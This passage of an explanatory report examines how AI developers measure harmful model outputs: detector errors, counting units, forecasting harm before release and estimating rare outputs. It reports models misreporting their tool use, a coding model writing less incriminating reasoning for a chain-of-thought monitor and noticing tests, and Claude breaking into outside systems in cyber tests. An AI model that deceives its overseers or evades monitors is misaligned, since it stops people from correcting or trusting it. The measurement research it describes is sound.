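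The researchers found some classification mistakes only when they summarised what the flagged conversations had in common. One scale measured whether users treated Claude as an authority over them. Among 539 conversations rated moderate or severe, the second most common pattern was the reverse, with users making Claude call *them* "Master". Some others were coding sessions with phrases like "Problem solved, my master" in the code. The published 95% confidence intervals (0.045% to 0.052% for distorted beliefs, for example) account only for sampling error, not for mistakes like these. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their results as a broad picture rather than precise rates.

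Outsiders could check part of this by running the researchers' published prompts on a public collection of chats, having people rate the same chats, and counting the mismatches. Anthropic has similarly had outside research partners test their settings for its analysis tool on the public WildChat dataset before using them on Claude conversations. But the detector's error rates on WildChat may not hold for Claude's traffic. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so even its own staff may be unable to review the originals later.

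Because of that limit, Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to look for a trend. The rate of moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but the people who rate conversations may also have changed. For example, if newer models make fewer plain errors, users will complain about errors less often, and personal conversations will make up more of the ratings. The researchers could not determine how much of the rise came from the models.

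### Users, conversations and messages

OpenAI counted users and messages, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations. The choice can change a rate several times over without any change in what happened. In this invented example, 100,000 people each have five conversations in a week and send six messages in each:

| Unit | Total | With signs of emotional reliance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
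| Users | 100,000 | 150 | 0.15% |
| Conversations | 500,000 | 300 | 0.06% |
| Messages | 3,000,000 | 900 | 0.03% |

The top and bottom rows match OpenAI's figures for emotional reliance. The figure is smaller for messages than for users, so a company or a journalist could report whichever one gives the impression they want.

The units also respond differently to changes in use. If the same people each start sending another 30 messages a week about spreadsheets, the message share halves to 0.015%, but the number of people who are too attached to the chatbot stays the same. The mix of topics similarly affects the Claude figures. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software made up about 40% of use, so the overall rate would rise if programmers moved to another product.

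False alarms can distort a count of users more than a count of messages. Correctly flagged messages tend to come from the same people repeatedly, while false alarms may be scattered across many users. Suppose a detector flags 900 messages, of which 810 are correct and come from 60 people, and 90 are false alarms from 90 other people. The message count is then 90% correct. But if one flagged message is enough to count a user, 90 of the 150 flagged users, or 60%, are counted by mistake. A developer who has checked the detector on single messages can't assume that the user count is equally reliable.

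The share of users also depends on the period it covers, and OpenAI gives only a weekly figure. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the share over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people each week.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. This adds the assumption that the hypothetical service would have the same rate as Claude. The estimate is also a number of conversations, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's figure of a million people a week. Claude's rate of severe vulnerability, one conversation in 300, includes crises such as domestic abuse and financial collapse that OpenAI's categories don't cover, so it doesn't show that Claude's users are worse off than ChatGPT's.

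Detectors for the same subject can count different things. Anthropic runs a suicide and self-harm classifier on Claude conversations and shows users a banner with crisis resources when it triggers. The classifier is designed to trigger on fiction about suicide too, which is sensible for a banner, but counting its flags would overstate how many users are suicidal. Anthropic's post about the classifier doesn't report how often it triggers in live traffic. The post does report tests of Claude's responses, and those results also depend on whether single messages or whole conversations are tested. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations.

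Some published numbers are totals with no denominator. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. Such a total can rise because there are more users or because detection has improved, and it can fall when a company fixes a detector. For example, after a retraining described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, one classifier flags far fewer harmless biology questions, so its flag count would drop even if users asked the same questions as before.

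### Agreement with a costlier classifier

In October 2026, Anthropic described a detector called self-assessment. Right after replying, Claude judges whether the conversation is potentially harmful and records the reason, the category, the priority and whether it refused. Users don't see the result. According to Business Today, self-assessment has run since June on a large part of Claude's traffic. It doesn't block conversations, so it doesn't remove the ones it is supposed to count, though Anthropic's other safeguards still block some.

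Business Today reports that self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 identified 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged. For high-priority conversations, the figure was 94%, and the reported false-positive rate was 1%.

The 78% is a share of the other classifier's flags, so it is not sensitivity, which is a share of all harmful conversations. Some of those flags may be wrong, and the calculation leaves out any harmful conversations the other classifier missed.

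Suppose 1,000 conversations are truly harmful. The costlier classifier flags 700 of them, misses 300, and also flags 300 harmless ones. Self-assessment repeats 780 of its 1,000 flags. The numbers are invented, but they show how little the agreement settles:

| | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags repeated, out of 700 | 480 | 700 |
| Wrong flags repeated, out of 300 | 300 | 80 |
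| Missed harmful conversations caught, out of 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Agreement with the costlier classifier | 78% | 78% |
| Sensitivity to real harm | 48% | 100% |

The true sensitivity could lie anywhere in between, but there is reason to worry that it is in the lower half. One language model may well miss the same harmful conversations as another. Self-assessment has a further weakness because the model is judging a conversation it has just taken part in. If Claude mistook a romance scam for kind advice when it replied, it may make the same mistake when it classifies the conversation. If self-assessment repeats 78% of the other classifier's correct flags and misses every harmful conversation that the other classifier missed, its sensitivity in this example is 55%.

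The 94% figure has the same limitation. It also omits dangerous conversations that the more compute-intensive classifier did not flag, which are the cases a developer would most like to know about.

Business Today doesn't say what the 1% is a share of. If it is the share of harmless conversations that were flagged, as is usual, most of the flags would be false, because harm is rare. If it is the share of flags that were false, the detector would be extremely precise. If the costlier classifier also decided which conversations were harmless, any real harm that only self-assessment detected would count as a false positive, and self-assessment would look less accurate than the classifier even if it were more accurate.

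A company that can't afford to run the expensive classifier on everything can use the comparison to see how many flags it would lose by using the cheap one. To learn about harm, people would have to read some conversations that both detectors flagged, some that only one flagged, and a random sample of those that neither flagged.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports a similar figure for another Anthropic classifier, which detects harmful questions about nuclear weapons. It says the classifier caught 94.8% of them in tests and raised no false alarms. The test prompts were synthetic and built on a US government agency's list of warning signs, so the right answers were known. The 94.8% is therefore a real sensitivity, but only for synthetic prompts, and Anthropic also trained the classifier on prompts of this kind. Self-assessment's 94%, by contrast,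 comes from real conversations for which nobody knows the right answers.

### From 1,197 flags to no confirmed misuse

Anthropic pays outside contractors to converse with its models and give feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, a fault kept the filters meant to block help with biological weapons from running on the platforms these contractors used. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on a Risk Report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The fault had also switched off logging, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts and have Claude Sonnet 5 scan every human message for harmful biological content.

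| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Sonnet 5 as high risk | 1,197 |
| … from Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| … from other red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | 378 |
| … from neither | 62 |
| Clearly concerning misuse among those 62 | 0 |

Staff read all 62 and found a handful of conversations that could serve both good and bad purposes, but nothing worse. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts, but the audit confirmed no misuse. Sonnet 5 could still have read every one correctly, because misuse depends on who is asking and why. A tester who asks how to grow a pathogen, to see whether the model refuses, writes much the same words as someone who wants to grow it.

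The audit ruled out most of the transcripts based on their source. Staff read a random 30 of the 378 other red-teaming transcripts and found nothing clearly concerning. At 95% confidence, that result is consistent with up to about 35 concerning transcripts among the 378. One would normally expect far fewer, since the red-teamers were doing their job. But Anthropic writes that a malicious person could probably have been hired by one of its vendors during this period, and that a red-teaming role would have given them the necessary access. Their transcripts would have been in the group that staff only sampled.

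The Next Web's account doesn't suggest that anyone read transcripts that Sonnet 5 had not flagged, so the count of zero may cover only the transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged. Anthropic also thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk of an attack because most of the conversations were short. That argument doesn't depend on the scan, but it is about likelihood and doesn't provide another count.

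An automated search can also miss incidents by leaving out transcripts. When Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems, it found three incidents. A fourth turned up later in transcripts that the search had left out.

Staff would have learned almost nothing from reading unflagged contractor chats at random. If they had read 3,000 exchanges and found no misuse, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, or 133,000 of the 133 million. A less laborious check would be to have biologists write a few hundred dangerous requests in the style of real contractors, mix them into the transcripts, and count how many Sonnet 5 flags. This would estimate its sensitivity, at least for the kinds of request the biologists thought of. Staff could also have ranked the unflagged transcripts by how suspicious Sonnet 5 rated them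 and read more of the highest-ranked ones.

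## Forecasts of harm rates before release and estimates of rare outputs

Developers can measure harm rates in live traffic only after releasing a model, but they need an estimate earlier to decide whether to release it. OpenAI makes this estimate using conversations from the previous model. Some harms are still too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. To estimate their rates, researchers either make the model misbehave more often and correct the estimate for the increase, or extrapolate from the riskiest prompts they have.

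### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls its replay method Deployment Simulation. It is the method behind the estimate that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns might be harassment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
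2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grader prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count the simulated replies it flags. The flagged share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare.

They tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026 (the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before replying). Eleven of the 20 categories are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly cover dishonesty by the model, such as inventing the result of a web search. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in every conversation, simulated or real. The sample excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations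 with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest evidence, because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcome. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they worked out afterwards what the method would have forecast.

### How close the forecasts came

These are six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
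|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly the threefold rise in the rate of lying about tools. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

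Across 60 category-release pairs, forecasts and outcomes correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the categories differ enormously in frequency, from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and any forecast that gets their order roughly right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change from GPT-5.2.

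Williams and colleagues had preregistered a stricter test of whether the simulation beats that no-change assumption, and it did not. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), mostly because of its forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Its success on lying about tools offset only part of those losses.

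The simulation came closer than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine steadier categories. This is encouraging because developers most want to foresee large changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will stay steady.

A developer may only want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and OpenAI's difficult prompts predicted this across all three model changes and the nine categories covered by both methods. Among the 13 cases with large changes, the simulation got the direction right in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts couldn't show a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation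 was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7, which is a smaller lead based on few cases.

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. Later they corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods, which made the simulation look worse by comparison. On rates for disallowed content, the simulation's advantage over difficult prompts had a p-value of 0.13 with the March forecasts, 0.006 with the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. They report each of these steps and say that the last figure doesn't count as confirmation. The simulation probably predicts rates better than difficult prompts do, but the evidence comes from one release.

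To find the source of the errors, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from its real rates must come from the simulation. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, which depends on how the browser tool behaves. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI can improve the simulation through engineering, but it has less control over what users do, and they may ask for different things when they get a more capable model.

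### The same grader on both sides

When OpenAI checks a forecast, it compares one automatic count with another. With $s$ and $f$ again standing for sensitivity and false-positive rate, let $p_{\text{sim}}$ and $p_{\text{live}}$ be the true rates of harm in the simulated and the real replies. The test looks at the ratio of the two flag rates:

$$\frac{q_{\text{live}}}{q_{\text{sim}}} = \frac{s\,p_{\text{live}} + f(1 - p_{\text{live}})}{s\,p_{\text{sim}} + f(1 - p_{\text{sim}})}$$

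If the grader misses half of all harmful replies both before and after release and raises no false alarms, $s$ cancels. The forecast can then match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high as both.

False alarms are worse, because they make the forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose a grader catches every harmful reply but also wrongly flags 30 harmless ones per 100,000. The simulation contains 1 harmful reply per 100,000, and live traffic turns out to contain 5. The flag rates are then 31 and 35 per 100,000, so the forecast appears to be off by 13%, although harm is five times as common in live traffic as in the simulation. When harm is rare enough, the ratio of the two flag rates approaches 1 even if the forecast is badly wrong, and a developer could mistake a steady rate of grader errors for good forecasting.

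The test validates the replay by showing that old conversations, with a new model's replies, often yield roughly the count that the same graders later produce in live traffic. A developer can use that to spot a coming jump, as with lying about tools. The test is not evidence that the count equals the number of replies a careful reviewer would call harmful, let alone the number that hurt someone. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this. They define their rates as the output of fixed measurement procedures that may be imperfect, and they rely on earlier validation of the graders for OpenAI's system cards.

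Grader errors can also differ between the two sides of the comparison. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.5 card that removing personal details from conversations may lead to facts being wrongly flagged as fabricated, possibly more often for one model than for another. Human review of replies from both sides, weighted for how reviewers chose them, would make it possible to compare audited harm instead of flag rates.

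### Simulating coding agents

Replaying a coding agent is harder than replaying a chat because the agent runs commands, and an unreleased model running them on live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues gave this simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past examples of tool responses, and read-only access to some services. When asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, a judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

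OpenAI used the method on GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, with 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff. The monitor, which rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, flagged Astra at severity 3 on 34 tasks (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol on 73 (0.135%). That difference is too large to be sampling error, but it could partly reflect how the monitor works. The monitor relies on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting, and the same card reports that Astra puts less incriminating material there than Sol does. The two models would have the same rate of severe misbehaviour if the monitor recognised Astra's only 47% as often as Sol's. OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions can be recognised without the reasoning, which makes so large a drop in sensitivity less likely for the most destructive cases.

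Astra may also have noticed the simulation. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, but this exclusion addresses only awareness that a model wrote down. The replay had looked much more natural in ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues found that a detector labeled 5.12% of simulated GPT-5.2 conversations and 5.38% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of conventional tests.

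### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access. They took about 100,000 conversations, had five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each, and graded the results in 19 categories.

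The WildChat forecasts were less accurate but still useful. Their correlation with the real rates was 0.65, and 95% of them fell within a factor of about 11. In Williams and colleagues' analysis of three of the models, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at about its real rate with WildChat, although no model people were using in 2023 behaved that way.

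Forecasts based on WildChat were least accurate for agentic behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to multi-step work with tools, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, as for the other categories. That ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. A few extreme errors or a different kind of average may explain the discrepancy. Larger errors for agentic behaviour are still plausible, because the sampled conversations gave a model few opportunities to misreport long tasks. About two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

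An outside researcher also can't read the model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, as one would expect, since grading it depends on how unsure the model was.

Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, asking GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll offer two possible explanations. Ordinary conversations may reveal how a model would behave in extreme ones, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults such as overcompliance and made-up facts. Both rankings come from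 automatic judges, so their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

### What it means to find nothing

Suppose a developer replays 100,000 conversations and finds no case of some terrible behaviour. If each reply is harmful with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of finding none in $n$ replies is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing is the one at which this chance is 5%:

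$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of n replies finds no harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful replies is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 100,000 replies, the limit is 0.003%. A service that produces a billion replies could then give 30,000 harmful ones, and the test would still have had a 5% chance of finding none. The true number may also be zero. To lower the limit to one harmful reply in a billion, the developer would have to check three billion replies and find none harmful.

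The rule assumes that the sample resembles real use and that the detector misses nothing. If the detector's sensitivity is 50%, the limit doubles to 60,000 harmful replies in a billion. In Astra's simulation of 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged nothing at severity 4, the level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the same rule, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000, and higher if the monitor would miss such plans.

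Williams and colleagues used a stricter version of this reasoning to look for unknown kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. They assumed that their automatic audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind with a true rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average and have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten unknown kinds raises the total risk of missing one to 5%. The audit found nothing new, so they concluded that no new kind had a rate above 0.00286%.

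The forecast depends mostly on the assumption about the audit. The evidence for that assumption is one behaviour, calculator hacking, which was fairly common and which the audit would have caught in GPT-5.1. The GPT-5.5 card reports a less reassuring experiment with OpenAI's monitor for coding agents. OpenAI deleted the description of a known category from the monitor's instructions to simulate misbehaviour nobody had anticipated. The monitor still rated 95% of the severe cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3, and human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4. This is a different detector, but the experiment shows how sharply a detector's sensitivity can fall when its instructions don't describe the misbehaviour.

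### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply if it gets the same request 10,000 times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it generated 10,000 random replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

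Drawing 10,000 replies to every request is expensive. If the probability of a harmful reply is one in 10,000, a sample of 500 has a 95% chance of containing none. *Importance sampling* gets around this by drawing the replies from another model that misbehaves more often, and then weighting each reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. It is the same correction that Pinterest applies to posts it has deliberately oversampled. If $p(x \mid c)$ is the original model's probability of writing reply $x$ to request $c$, and $q(x \mid c)$ is the unsafe model's, the estimate from $k$ replies is

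$$\hat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\,h(x_i; c)$$

where $h$ is 1 if the detector calls the reply harmful and 0 if not.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe model gives the same kinds of reply half the time. Each harmful reply then has a weight of about 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Among 500 replies from the unsafe model, about 250 are harmful. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. This estimate uses about 250 harmful replies, whereas 500 replies sampled directly from the original model would probably include none.

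Angell and colleagues make the unsafe model by *activation steering*. They compare the original model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then push the activity in the direction that makes refusal less likely. If they push too hard, the unsafe model writes things the original never would, which makes the weights erratic and the estimate worse. To keep the two models close, they mix some of the original model's word probabilities into the unsafe model's, and can switch back to the original model after the first few words of the reply. They choose the settings by searching on a tenth of the requests.

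The results matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison is a weak check on smaller probabilities because the reference values come from 10,000 direct samples, which contain one harmful reply on average when the probability is one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful replies. They report some far smaller values, such as $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4, which direct sampling could never confirm. If the original model's rare harmful replies were of a kind that the unsafe model almost never writes, the estimate would usually be too low, and the sample would not reveal the error.

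An estimate for one request is also a poor guide to other wordings of it. Angell and colleagues had a language model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Expected harm in use therefore depends on how people phrase their requests, which the method doesn't measure. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to a commercial model.

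### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Even exact probabilities for 1,000 prompts leave open what the worst of 100,000 would do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to answer this by extrapolation. They call the chance that a prompt draws the bad behaviour its *elicitation probability*, and look at how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases. Let $Q(n)$ be the value that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests, for a broad class of distributions, that for large $n$

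$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

They estimate the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest prompts in the test set and then read off $Q(n)$ for a larger $n$. In practice, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion each time $n$ grows tenfold. In this invented example, it shrinks by a quarter:

| One prompt in … | has an elicitation probability above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-8}$ | measured |
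| 1,000 | $10^{-6}$ | measured |
| 10,000 | $10^{-4.5}$, or about 0.00003 | forecast |
| 100,000 | $10^{-3.4}$, or about 0.0004 | forecast |

A small error in the measured rows leads to larger errors in the rows below them. If the second value had been $10^{-5.6}$, the last would be about 0.0018, more than four times as high. Such errors are likely because the fit uses only ten prompts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for up to 90,000. For the riskiest prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so the remaining misses were often very large. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ten, had an average error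 of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the original method. Forecasts that are too high are preferable to ones that are too low when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

In all these tests, the future prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when attackers adapt or users change. Angell and colleagues, who used a similar forecast with their own estimates, split 7,725 reworded requests at random into a test set and a "deployment" set. The forecast worked well, but both sets presumably contained rewordings of the same 309 requests, which makes the task easier than forecasting for new requests.

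The chemical and biological tests also mostly use stand-ins for the probability of a harmful reply. To save computation, Jones and colleagues usually measured how likely the model was to write one particular harmful sentence, or a revealing keyword within it. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole replies and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. For chlorine gas the keyword is "bleach", so a safety warning that mentioned bleach would count as instructions.

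### False alarms among rare events

Such a crude detector is fine for testing whether extrapolation works. But false alarms distort estimates of the real rate even more here than in the earlier examples, because the harm is so much rarer. A detector might catch every case of a harm that occurs once in ten million replies, but wrongly flag one harmless reply in 100,000. In a billion replies, it would flag the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so the estimate would be about 101 times the true rate.

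Importance sampling doesn't remove this error, because the formula estimates how often the detector would flag the original model's replies. In the example with 500 replies, the other 250 are refusals, which the original model is about twice as likely to write as the unsafe model. Each refusal therefore has a weight of about 2. If the detector wrongly flags one of them, perhaps because the refusal quotes the request, the estimate rises by about 2 / 500 = 0.004, which is 40 times the true probability.

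Angell and colleagues use a judge that gives scores in steps of 0.25, and they count 0.75 or more as harmful. The judge seems to raise few false alarms. For 82.1% of the requests to one model, Olmo 3 7B, it flagged none of 10,000 replies. If the false-positive rate was the same for every request, it can't have been much above one in 50,000. But that rate would also be enough to explain every flag on Olmo's replies. Angell and colleagues list the judge's fallibility among their limitations.

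Extrapolation is vulnerable in a different way, because it relies on the ten prompts with the highest readings. If some prompts confuse a detector more than others, those ten may be the most confusing ones, in which case the forecast describes how the detector's mistakes grow with scale. False alarms can also hide a real trend. A detector that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would give every prompt in the table a reading of at least 0.0001, so the two measured rows would look the same and the fitted line would be flat.

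According to the Astra card, for example, the monitor has assigned severity 4 on OpenAI's scale only by mistake or in artificial tests. Any severity-4 rate from real traffic so far would have reflected only false alarms.

Flags for rare harms are few enough for people to read. Reviewers could read all 10,100 flags in the billion-reply example to find the 100 real cases. With importance sampling, they should start with the flagged replies with the largest weights, since one wrongly flagged refusal can outweigh 250 correct flags. Reviewing the flags removes false alarms from the estimate, but the estimate still omits harmful replies that the detector missed.

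## Studies that compare detector outputs with effects on people

Even an accurate count of harmful replies doesn't measure how many people were harmed. A few studies have examined both what a model wrote and what happened to people.

### Four factors in expected harm

The damage that a model adds through one kind of misuse in a year is roughly a product of four factors:

$$\text{added harm} = N \times p \times u \times c$$

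$N$ is *exposure*, the number of risky requests people make, and $p$ is the chance that the model gives a harmful response. The *uplift* $u$ is how much a harmful response raises the chance that the person goes on to cause damage, compared with what they could have done without the model. $c$ is the size of that damage. In this invented example, the model is equally likely to give a harmful response to three kinds of request:

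| | Burglary | Scam messages | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky requests a year ($N$) | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a harmful response ($p$) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful responses | 20,000 | 4,000 | 20 |
| Uplift per harmful response ($u$) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| Damage per case ($c$) | $2,000 | $1,000 | $10 billion |
| Expected added damage | $4,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |

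On a fixed set of test prompts, a perfect detector would report 2% in every column, because it measures only $p$. In live traffic, the number of flags would also reflect exposure, but these counts (20,000, 4,000 and 20) rank the three kinds of misuse in the opposite order to the damage. Well-chosen severity weights could stand in for $c$, but the weighted counts would still omit uplift, because it depends on what the reader already knew, could find elsewhere and was able to do.

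Uplift can be zero, if a search engine would have given the same answer, or negative, if wrong instructions waste a criminal's time. Multiplying averages also assumes the factors are unrelated. If the few people able to carry out an attack are also the best at getting a model to comply, the true figure is higher than the product.

### A worked version for cybercrime

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar calculation to compare the danger thresholds that AI companies set for themselves. For each type of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. They add up these differences and multiply the total by an *exposure scalar*, which depends on how the developer releases the model. The scalar is 1 for a public paid service,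 lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for a model that anyone can download.

For a publicly available model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the result is $67.9 billion of extra damage a year. Most of the inputs are assumptions:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year without AI | Outside estimate, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion |
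| Division of that damage between ten types of attack | Assumed, and fitted to add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attacks made possible by AI | Assumed |
| Higher success rates with AI | Assumed, partly guided by tests in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Damage per successful attack | Assumed to be the same with and without AI |
| Exposure scalars | Assumed, with no source |
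| Help that AI gives to defenders | Set to zero |

Uncertainty in the first row alone puts the result between about $14 billion and $136 billion. Anterola and colleagues treat their dollar figures as illustrative. Their only strong claim is about public release, where the estimated harm exceeds their $1 billion reference level across that whole range. The claim still depends on the other rows. At the central estimate, they in effect assume that AI adds about 14% to worldwide cybercrime damage, and the total would fall below $1 billion only if AI added less than 0.2%. That leaves a lot of room for error, though nobody has measured how much AI adds. About 73% of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, against which defenders can also use AI. If defenders offset three-quarters of that part, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

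The model has no separate term for the chance of a harmful response. A developer's measured failure rate would affect only the exposure scalar, an assumed number that also depends on the quality of the developer's identity checks, the number of stolen accounts and the security of the language model's files. Even a perfect detector would supply only one of the inputs needed to estimate that scalar.

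Anterola and colleagues give no figure for biological weapons. Researchers can check assumptions about cybercrime against records of breaches and losses, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to have observed how many happen each year, how often they succeed or how many casualties they cause.

Yu and colleagues combine their prevalence-weighted failure rates with estimates of severity and calculate a liability on the order of $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. The two totals don't contradict each other, because they cover different harms and very different numbers of users. Neither could have been calculated from a detector's output alone.

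### Emotional use of ChatGPT

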